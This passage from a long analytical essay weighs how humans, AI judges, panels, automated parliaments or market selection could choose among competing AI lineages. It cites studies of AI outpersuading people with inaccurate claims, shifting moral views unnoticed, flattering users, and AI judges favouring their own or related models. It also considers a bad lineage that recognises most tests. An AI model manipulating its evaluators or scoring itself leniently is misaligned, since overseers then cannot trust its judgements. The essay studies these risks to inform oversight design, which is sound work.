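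A lineage could also win over a judge by argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Participants didn't know whether their partner was an AI or a human.

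The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

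The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship to whether they felt their partner had made things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

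This suggests requiring every lineage to present its case to a human judge at human length and speed. The judge could still be swayed, because the coached debaters moved opinion by almost 10 points under the same limits. None of these experiments had an AI argue for its own values against rivals who could answer back, and their replies might make people harder to mislead.

### Whose judgement counts

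After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. People who want different things from an AI may also disagree about which lineage is best. If they do, the choice depends on who judges.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, measured some of this disagreement by giving people and AI models the same questionnaire. It covers five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each of its ten scenarios sets two of them against each other. In one, after a bad day at work, a user with little in savings asks for help writing a letter to resign immediately. Helpfulness favours going through the user's finances and options first, while autonomy favours just writing the letter.

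The final sample was 1,649 adults in the United States. They answered every scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and only consistent answers counted. A person's profile is the share of these answers that went to each value. AI models answered the same scenarios in 21 wordings, also in both orders, and the analysis includes the 23 models that answered consistently enough.

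| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

No value came first for more than a third of people, and 37% of people had a top value that was not the top value of any model. Mitic and colleagues also compared the full range of people's profiles with the full range of models' profiles. Because the five shares in a profile add up to 100%, each profile is a point in a four-dimensional space, and a group's range is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points. The models' range had about 2% of the volume of the people's.

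The 2% figure makes the gap sound larger than it is. Volume shrinks very quickly in four dimensions, and the models were spread about 39% as widely as the people in each direction (0.39 to the fourth power is about 0.02). Adding respondents can only widen a range like this, and there were 1,649 people but only 23 models. But the 2% comes from a cautious estimate that gives the models' profiles as much random noise as the people's. With all the data on the models, the figure is 0.1%.

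People may also disagree less than their first choices suggest. On average, those who put safety first gave it only 8 percentage points more weight than their second value. Equity had the fewest supporters, but they favored it most strongly, by an average of 20 points over their second value. A vote that counted only first choices would not reflect this difference. On these figures, the representative council of 100 Americans described earlier would have about 33 members who put safety first and 8 who put equity first.

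Political identity had little to do with people's answers, so changing the balance of parties on such a council might not change its verdict much. Adding people from other countries might change it more, but Mitic and colleagues surveyed only Americans, recruited through an online panel. They also wrote the scenarios themselves, left out values such as concern for future generations, and tested models only in their default settings, which users can often change.

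More importantly, the questionnaire asks how an assistant should behave, not which values are best. Someone might want an assistant to write the resignation letter without a lecture, and still think that honesty or equality matters far more in deciding what to do with a galaxy. The results are better evidence of which assistants people would choose than of which lineage they would endorse after reflection. They still suggest that today's models would make a rather narrow hedge, even though the models come from six competing developers.

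### Ratings, experts and deliberation

Quick ratings are easy to collect from almost everyone, but they mostly record first impressions, which flattery can easily improve. Experts have more time and a better idea of what to look for. In OpenAI's case, some experts sensed a problem that hadn't shown up in users' ratings, although they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

Expertise may not protect a panel very well against persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is fairly small, though none of these people were specialists. A small panel is also an easier target than a whole population, because a lineage could study each member. Somebody would have to choose the panel too, which brings back the credentials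 problem.

Long deliberation gives people time to hear objections and notice when they have been flattered, but it is hard to know whether it has improved their moral views or only changed them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily those views could change without improving. The researchers built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules, as deontologists do, and another that reasoned from overall well-being, as utilitarians do. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one or the other. In half the dilemmas, harming someone would produce a better overall result, and in the other half it wouldn't. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds so they could score deontological and utilitarian leanings separately.

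The two groups had similar scores a week before the conversations. Afterwards, each had moved towards its own chatbot's theory, and they differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on the deontological score and 1.0 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.5 and 0.7. In a second experiment, with 274 people, the deontological chatbot also made participants less willing to vote for new policies on issues like abortion, vaccination and surveillance, although it had never discussed those policies.

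Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But people can internalize bad arguments as well as good ones. Each person was assigned a chatbot at random, and the assignment determined which way their moral views moved. Both groups may have learned something true, since each came to give more weight to a consideration that many philosophers take seriously. But a judge whose verdict depends on which adviser they happened to get isn't recognizing the better lineage.

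A smaller study found that one chatbot could make the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a person had rated harshly, and for strictness about acts they had rated mildly. On average, mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and harsh ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and both changes lasted at least two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had chatted about neutral topics, so they may not have noticed its influence. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out another explanation, that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway.

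In these experiments, each person heard from a single chatbot that argued for one side. A real deliberation would include opposing arguments and other people, and might go much better. Researchers could check by giving separate groups different AI advisers and seeing whether the groups reached the same verdict. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with plenty of time would converge if there is a correct moral view, and says that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there is one. Divergence would be a clear warning that the advisers were deciding the outcome, though convergence would be weak evidence if all the advisers had learned from the same text.

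Waiting before deciding could also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge could therefore hear from the lineages, stop talking to them for several months, and then decide. However, the participants had talked to the persuasive AI only briefly, and a judge who used one of the lineages every day for work and advice would never have those months without contact.

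## AI systems and AI-run institutions as the judge

Judging ten lineages would take people an enormous amount of work. In the earlier example, the judge had to check about 18,500 promises to expose a bad lineage that recognized most tests. The lineages might also go through dozens of generations in a single human generation, so a human verdict could be out of date before anyone acted on it. An AI judge could read all the records, work through far more arguments than a human council could, and finish while the lineages were still much the same. It could apply one standard to every case without getting tired. People could also rerun it on the same case with one detail changed, whereas a human council would remember its previous verdict.

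Developers would probably build an AI judge from an existing model, so it would carry the values of that model's lineage. A judge from a bad lineage would probably favour other lineages that share its faults. To be sure of taking the judge from a good lineage, we would already need to know which lineages were good, and we would then have little need for a judge.

There is some direct evidence that AI judges favour their descendants. In one experiment in *Preference Leakage* (2025), a model descended from the judge wrote the training data for a new "student" model. The judge favoured this student, with an average bias of 19.3% on the paper's measure. When the data came from a different model in the same series as the judge, the bias was 8.9%. So a judge's preferences can persist through at least two steps of training and influence its verdict on the final model.

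### A single judge with a written standard

In the simplest design, one AI judge receives a record of what each lineage has done and a written standard, such as a list of things a good lineage does or avoids. The judge checks each lineage against each item, adds up the marks and ranks the lineages.

The standard an AI judge applies can be flawed from the start, because whoever writes it is still uncertain about what is good. If an item in the standard is vague, the judge has to interpret it using its own values. To apply "treats the weak decently", for example, the judge has to decide what decency towards an obsolete AI system would involve. More precise items leave less room for interpretation, but they don't stop a judge from favouring its own side.

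Much of the early work on this bias, called self-preference, dates from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models' preference for their own answers correlated with their ability to recognize them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that researchers had paid little attention to reducing the bias. The bias also varies widely between models. In *UDA* (2025), some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers didn't solve the problem. Large models tended to favour their own answers more when the names were hidden than when they saw the real ones, while smaller models did the opposite.

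Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether a precise standard would reduce AI judges' bias toward their own answers. They gave 12 judges criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it.

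GPT-5 was the most extreme case. It judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failed test when the code was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest, so GPT-5's mistakes being harder to spot may not fully explain the gap.

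A judge can be accurate overall and still rank lineages unfairly. Suppose two lineages, one of them the judge's own, each break 100 promises. If the judge overlooks 20 broken promises by its own lineage and one by the other, it will report 80 for its own and 99 for the other, and the difference will look like a difference in character.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a test of medical conversations in which many of the criteria are matters of opinion. They had no answer key, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and a small Gemma model gave itself almost 11, while the Llama models showed no strong bias towards themselves. Self-preference was stronger on communication than on accuracy, which is a bad sign for judging values, because most of the important questions there are more like the communication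 criteria. The bias was considerably worse when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria, so a judge of lineages should probably assess each lineage separately.

### A panel drawn from several lineages

One possible remedy for self-preference is to take one judge from each lineage, give them all the same records and standard, and average their scores, with no judge scoring its own lineage. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

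Excluding a judge's own lineage might not be enough, because judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance with a score called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

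For example, suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of the questions and both will choose the same wrong option on 3%, so they will agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option, not just its top choice.

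Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers to thousands of difficult questions without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown that resemblance causes the higher marks.

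If AI judges favour lineages closely related to their own, a panel of them would tend to favour whichever type of lineage was most common. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of ten lineages, eight of which are closely related while the other two resemble nobody, and every judge adds 5 points for a close relative. Even if no judge scores its own lineage, each of the eight gets the bonus from seven of its nine judges, which raises its average by about 4 points. The two unusual lineages get no bonus. Diverse lineages are preserved partly in case an unusual one is the good one, and this panel would be biased against it.

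Panels have another weakness, which is that their members tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is only as reliable as the average from this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

We can apply this to the earlier example, in which the good lineage has a quality of 60, the other nine have a quality of 50, and each test has an error of 10. This time, ten judges each test every lineage, and the lineage with the highest average score receives 80% of the resources.

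| Correlation between judges' errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Chance of picking the good lineage | Good lineage's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 92% | 0.76 |
| 0.21 | 3.5 | 63% | 0.52 |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 44% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.21 between judges removes half of the panel's advantage over a single judge, and a correlation of 0.56 removes more than four-fifths. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five independent judges.

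In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten AI judges which of two responses was better. The judges were five open-weight models, each given two kinds of prompt, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. For a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), it was 0.56. Each of the three was right at least 91% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Goel and colleagues had already found that, among 130 earlier models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

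*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence in a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges answered questions such as whether one statement follows from another, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. When all nine agreed on the main dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges.

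In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops and found that the panel beat every individual judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli could identify the best judge only by having the correct answers. When judging values, nobody would know which judge was best, so a panel may be the better choice even if one member could outperform it.

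Mixing different kinds of judge helps somewhat, but weak judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate than its best members. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority was right slightly more often. But the three leading models from different companies were still more accurate on their own, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

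Different lineages might be more useful for finding evidence than for voting on it. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that diverse teams of AI agents would search more widely and be slower to settle on a wrong answer. Its example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid after an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right. Similarly, an AI from one lineage might notice a cruelty that the others had never thought to look for. But judges of values may have no equivalent of the experiments that eventually let ulcer researchers settle their dispute.

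### An automated moral parliament

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes turning the moral parliament described earlier into software. Each theory's delegate has three AI models: a generator that proposes answers, a modifier that revises other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 according to the delegate's theory.

In their example, twenty people are stranded on an island with limited food. The deontologist delegate proposes equal shares, the utilitarian wants to feed people according to how much they can help the group, and the virtue ethicist wants to give food to those in need. The answers then circulate until every other delegate has revised each one. The deontologist's proposal ends up as a share based on need, with a duty not to lie about how much one needs. Finally, all the evaluators score all the answers. If w is the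 credence that the designer gives to each theory and s is its evaluator's score, the answer with the highest total wins:

total score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

To judge lineages, the parliament would score each one from its record. The final step is very similar to maximizing expected choice-worthiness, one of the rules the moral parliament was meant to improve on. Any bargaining has to happen during the revisions, where training rewards each modifier for satisfying the other theories as well as its own.

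Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They used 20 answers to controversial moral questions, which people had scored separately for how well they fitted deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT first saw 40 other answers with their scores, then gave each of the 20 answers three scores. In the baseline, the same models saw no examples and gave each answer one score to stand for all three theories. The loss was the sum of squared differences from the human scores.

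| Model | Loss with one score | Loss with examples and three scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The average reduction is 57.3%, which Ouwerx and colleagues report for the parliament as a whole. The comparison was very favourable to the parliament, because a single score can't match three different ones. For example, the answer that lying is acceptable if it prevents greater harm had human scores of 0, 1 and 0.3. The best possible single score, about 0.43, still produces a loss of 0.53. The parliament's models also had 40 examples to learn from, and the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from them.

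The result shows that language models can imitate people's scores for three theories reasonably well. It doesn't show that a parliament reaches better decisions, since no delegate proposed, revised or chose anything in the test. The parliament's verdict would also depend on which theories the designer included and how much credence each received. And if all the delegates ran on the same model, they would probably miss the same things, as the judges on a panel do.

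### Extrapolating what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the most ambitious design. A very advanced AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, rather than ask people what they want now. This would be "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we hope to be, and had matured together. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B.

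The AI would start with detailed knowledge of living people's minds and predict how their wishes would develop. It would measure how unpredictable each extrapolated wish was, how much it contradicted itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person today. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. A clear, strong wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky was already revising these agreement rules in the same essay.

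If the procedure were applied to the ten lineages, it might choose one, combine several or design an eleventh. It might also replace itself, because Yudkowsky intended it as a starting point from which humanity could choose a better procedure. He wanted to avoid giving an AI a fixed list of moral principles that its programmers might have got wrong.

He acknowledges that this doesn't remove the programmers' influence. They have to choose where the extrapolation starts, and different starting points might lead to different stable results. The AI might also have to guess how Fred would change over years of thought and conversation. If it filled the gaps with values from its own lineage, the result would partly reflect those values, even though it would look like what humanity would want after careful thought.

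The design also requires solving most of the technical alignment problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to people extremely confident they can align an AI with complicated goals. A failed attempt might be harmless if the AI detected the failure. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop or call a programmer if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

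Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, approve or veto the predicted outcome before the AI acts. But moral progress can look like a disaster to people who haven't been through it. He thinks even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge might likewise veto a good future because it was strange, and a judge who had learned to overlook strangeness might approve a terrible future.

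### A judge that never changes

An AI judge of lineages may have to choose many times over many generations, and would be of little use if its own values drifted between choices. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution's purpose stable for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

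Human institutions drift partly because their members die and successors interpret the founders' instructions differently. An AI institution could store its purpose as a complete digital mind and consult that mind about new cases. Keeping several copies would protect it from damage. If each of five copies of a rule had an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most of them would be corrupted is about one in 100,000, and the institution could replace damaged copies as they appeared.

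It is harder to stop an AI's values from changing as it learns. The institution could restart the original mind for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies differently and have them compare conclusions, or have less informed copies question more informed ones about their reasoning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that these methods may not remove every source of drift. They argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. The institution would also need enough power to prevent others from overthrowing it, and an alien civilization might still do so.

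This kind of stability would be very valuable in a good judge. Lineages couldn't gain an advantage by waiting for the judge to weaken, and they couldn't gradually persuade its staff to favour them. People could also take their time moving resources if they knew the same fair process would still exist in a thousand years.

But the same methods would protect a judge with a mistaken standard. A majority vote among copies can correct random changes, but not a mistake that every copy started with. When a well-informed copy disagrees with the original, the institution has to decide whether the copy has drifted or learned something. An institution worried about drift might reset the copy every time. Forethought considers one that halts philosophical progress to preserve its values. If the founders of such an institution had approved of slavery, it might never discover what was wrong with slavery.

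Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A judge could protect its procedures this way while leaving its verdicts open to change. For example, it could prevent bribery and the deletion of its records but still let a sound argument change its standard. Somebody would have to decide which arguments were sound, so the founders would lock in a view about good reasoning even if they left everything else open.

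### Checks that don't require the answer

People don't know which lineage is the good one, so they can't check whether an AI judge picks it, but they can test the judge on easier questions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For values, these examples would have to be easy cases such as pointless cruelty, so a judge that passed might still be wrong about harder questions, such as what to do with a galaxy.

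Testers could also add a betrayal to the record of a lineage's history, one that the lineage would have got away with, and see how far the judge lowered its score. The edited history is worse than the original whichever lineage is best. If the judge took 10 points off an unrelated lineage and only 3 off its own for the same betrayal, the testers would have found favouritism without knowing the correct score for either. They would also have to keep the judge from noticing the edits.

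Comparing judges with one another would also help. For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues took the difference between each judge's scores and the majority's, then subtracted the judge's average difference so that general leniency didn't look like bias. The results showed which models each judge favoured. The same calculation for ten lineages would show whether verdicts depended on the judge's lineage. It couldn't reveal a bias that all the judges shared, and more closely related judges would share more of their bias.

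Another check applies to the people who choose the judge. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are trying to build a safe AI. They ask themselves what advice they would give to a programmer whose values they despise. The programmer would refuse to adopt the terrorists' values, so they must look for a procedure that might correct serious errors in anyone, including themselves. Supporters of the ten lineages could likewise propose rules for appointing a judge without naming any lineage. They might well agree on some, such as a rule that no one may judge their own case. But people who knew which lineages were large or popular could still write neutral-sounding rules to suit themselves.

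A judge that passed all of these checks would have shown that it was competent on easy cases and treated lineages alike, but people would still have only indirect evidence about its values. Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. By that rule, people might let an AI judge investigate lineages and report their faults long before they let it move most of the world's resources, because they can check a report of a broken promise themselves.

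## Fitness as the judge

Unlike a human or AI judge, competition doesn't need anyone to carry out its results. A lineage that attracts more users, earns more money or makes more copies of itself gains influence whether or not anyone thinks it deserves to. But fitness can serve as a judge only if good lineages grow faster because they are good.

Some good qualities probably help a lineage grow. A lineage that cheated its users, for example, might lose them to an honest rival. But bad qualities can help too, since users also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. We have to add up these effects over many generations to see where they lead.

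### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that splits the change in an average from one generation to the next into two parts. Applied to goodness, it is:

change in average goodness = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is how good a lineage is, w is its fitness (the factor by which its resources grow in one generation) and w̄ is mean fitness. Cov(w, z) is positive if better lineages tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. Δz is the change in a lineage's own goodness when one generation passes its values to the next. E is an average across lineages, and every average weights each lineage by its current share of resources. The equation has no term for genes, so it applies to AI as well as to animals, as Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

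Suppose there are only two lineages, each with half of all resources. The good one has a goodness of 1 and stays the same size, so its fitness is 1. The bad one has a goodness of 0 and grows by 2% per generation, so its fitness is 1.02. Mean fitness is 1.01 and the covariance is −0.005. Average goodness therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.495 in one generation. That is a tiny loss, but it compounds:

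| Generations | Good lineage's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.04% |

If an AI generation lasts three months to a year, 100 generations take 25 to 100 years. People comparing the two lineages in any one year might not notice a 2% difference in growth.

The Δz term covers changes in transmission. If each retraining also made the good lineage 1% less good, average goodness would fall by another 0.005 in the first generation, so careless retraining could do as much harm as the gap in growth. Developers could also use retraining to roughly cancel the loss from selection, by raising the bad lineage's goodness by 0.01 in that generation.

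### When fitness ignores goodness

Fitness might be unrelated to goodness among ten lineages. One lineage will still grow fastest, perhaps because its systems are cheap to run, and if its advantage lasts, it will eventually hold nearly everything. The good lineage has a one-in-ten chance of being the fastest. If value is proportional to share, this does no harm on average.

Competition does a great deal of harm when returns are diminishing. If value is the square root of the good lineage's share, a hedge of ten equal, fixed shares is worth 0.32, and competition reduces that to 0.10. If 5% of resources is enough for full value, competition reduces the hedge's value from 1.00 to 0.10. The hedge gains from this kind of competition only when returns are increasing. Competition can therefore destroy most of a hedge's portfolio value without being biased against good values.

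Even a modest connection between goodness and growth matters a lot. Suppose the lineages' growth rates vary for reasons unrelated to goodness, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If being good raises a lineage's growth by 2 points, the good lineage will be the fastest of the ten about 34% of the time, slightly better than the 30% chance that today's best guess is right. If being good lowers growth by 2 points, the good lineage will be the fastest about 1.5% of the time. Fitness would then be about as bad a judge as the misled judge considered earlier, who was right 2% of the time, and competition could eventually move almost all resources to the fastest-growing lineage.

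Even a positive covariance doesn't show that fitness is a judge, because the good lineage may simply happen to be cheap to run.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

The replicator equation, the standard model of selection, gives each lineage's share in the next generation:

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise a probability in light of evidence, has the same form:

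new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. If someone starts with even odds between two hypotheses and then sees 100 independent pieces of evidence, each 1.02 times as likely under the second, their confidence in the first falls to 12%, the same as the good lineage's share after 100 generations.

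Competition among lineages resembles a slow, impartial inquiry into which is best, in that selection combines a huge number of small results, more than any council could read, and gives each its proper weight. But selection uses fitness where Bayesian updating would use likelihood, so the results are evidence about which lineage spreads fastest under current conditions. They are evidence about goodness only to the extent that goodness affects spreading. Running the competition for longer makes the answer more certain, but the answer is still about which lineage spreads fastest.

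The comparison also shows that mistakes are hard to undo. Just as a reasoner who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never revise it upwards, a lineage whose share reaches zero can't grow back. Before that point, recovery is possible but slow. If conditions changed after 400 generations so that the good lineage grew 2% faster than the bad one, it would need another 400 generations to grow from 0.04% back to half, assuming no accident wiped it out first.

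### Seeds and bets

Biologists know of hedges that work without a separate judge. A desert plant, for example, makes some seeds that sprout next year and some that stay dormant, a strategy called bet-hedging. Suppose half of all years are wet. A seed that sprouts in a wet year leaves four seeds, one that sprouts in a dry year leaves none, and a dormant seed just survives. If every seed sprouted, each would leave two on average, but the first dry year would end the line. If a third of them sprout, the population doubles in a wet year and shrinks by a third in a dry one. Its long-run growth is then about 15% a year, and no other fraction does better.

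In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the same rule for gamblers. If a bet returns four times the stake half the time and nothing otherwise, a gambler's money grows fastest in the long run when they stake a third of it each time. Staking everything each time would give a higher average return, but the gambler would almost certainly go broke.

Nobody has to decide afterwards which seeds should have sprouted. Seeds that sprout in a wet year grow into plants that produce more seeds, which is what success means for a plant. The gambler's winnings likewise come as money, which is what the gambler wanted. In both cases the reward is also the measure of success, so whatever the environment rewards is a success by definition.

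AI lineages that compete well gain users, money and copies, but people set up the diversity hedge to preserve good values. A plant that hedges its bets can carry on its line through any of its seeds, so it doesn't matter which ones survive. But the diversity hedge fails if nine worthless lineages survive and the good one dies out, however well AI as a whole is doing. Bet-hedging is a better model for risks that are bad under every value system, such as a design flaw that all AI systems share. Hendrycks notes that farmers similarly plant several varieties of seed so that one disease can't destroy a whole field.

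### Selection as a cure for drift

Hanson thinks that weak selection is itself a danger. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that compared with a few centuries ago, the world's cultures change faster from within, face weaker selection and differ less from one another. His concern is with norms and status markers that a whole community shares, rather than songs or technology, which individuals can easily vary. Shared norms and status markers improve only when some cultures do better than others. With few distinct cultures and little pressure on any of them, norms can drift away from whatever keeps a society going. He sees falling fertility as a sign of this drift, and expects it to shrink the population and bring innovation almost to a halt after a little over half a century's worth of progress at past rates.

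AI might restore the missing selection. If digital minds could multiply faster than the economy grew, and regulation allowed it, their wages would fall to subsistence. Cultures that handled this badly would fail, as human cultures once did. Hanson is less sure about cultural variety. Cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single world culture, but groups might handle the transition to AI differently and so create new cultures.

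In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is somewhat more hopeful, because people who don't want capitalism to control more of human life seem more willing to let it control AI. He thinks capitalism could drive cultural evolution strongly enough to end the drift. This could fail if people loved AIs enough to protect them from the market, or feared them enough to tie them to human culture by law. Hanson considers the loss of independent AI cultures a neglected downside of AI safety work.

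A reader objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several things. A culture can be good at spreading, at helping its members have children or, for AI, at making money for its owner. Modern capitalism makes a great deal of money but has low birth rates. The reader also asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures if the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out.

The ambiguity appears in the Price equation when z can stand for either fitness or goodness. If z is fitness, its covariance with fitness is the variance of fitness, which is never negative. Selection then raises average fitness whenever lineages differ in it, and does so faster when they differ more. Hanson is right that variety plus selection makes cultures more adaptive, but this would be true whatever the cultures valued. If z is goodness, the covariance can be positive or negative, so selection can raise or lower average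 goodness.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is bad. If the Amish eventually outnumber liberal societies because they have more children, selection has worked as it should. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their own culture that would be lost if a very different one replaced it. He wrote that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. This is a sensible reason to care about fitness, but it treats survival as necessary for keeping what is valuable, not as evidence of what is valuable. Similarly, a good AI lineage that can't pay its bills won't do much good, but solvency doesn't show which lineages are good.

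The spread of farming is a historical example of fitness rising while welfare fell. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains that farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers could outnumber hunter-gatherers and usually won when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Nobody chose this outcome, and no one at the time could have prevented it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces in this way and that almost no one would have chosen.

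Assadi also explains why people today may underestimate competition. Wealth is far above subsistence, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to remove less fit practices. Neither condition has to last. If growth and invention slowed, small differences in fitness could add up over hundreds of generations.

### How competition can produce cooperation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about what competition selects for. In a talk in December 2025, he argued that human kindness, love and friendship are products of harsh competition. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured feelings that make cooperation possible. Anger helps because it leads people to punish cheaters. In his view, even envy is useful, because it works against differences in power so large that the strongest can ignore everyone else.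 Other mammals have similar drives, which suggests that such values aren't unique to humans and that societies of AIs might develop something like them.

Millidge believes that this happens only under certain conditions, and he worries that AIs might not meet all of them:

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One AI might become stronger than all the others together |
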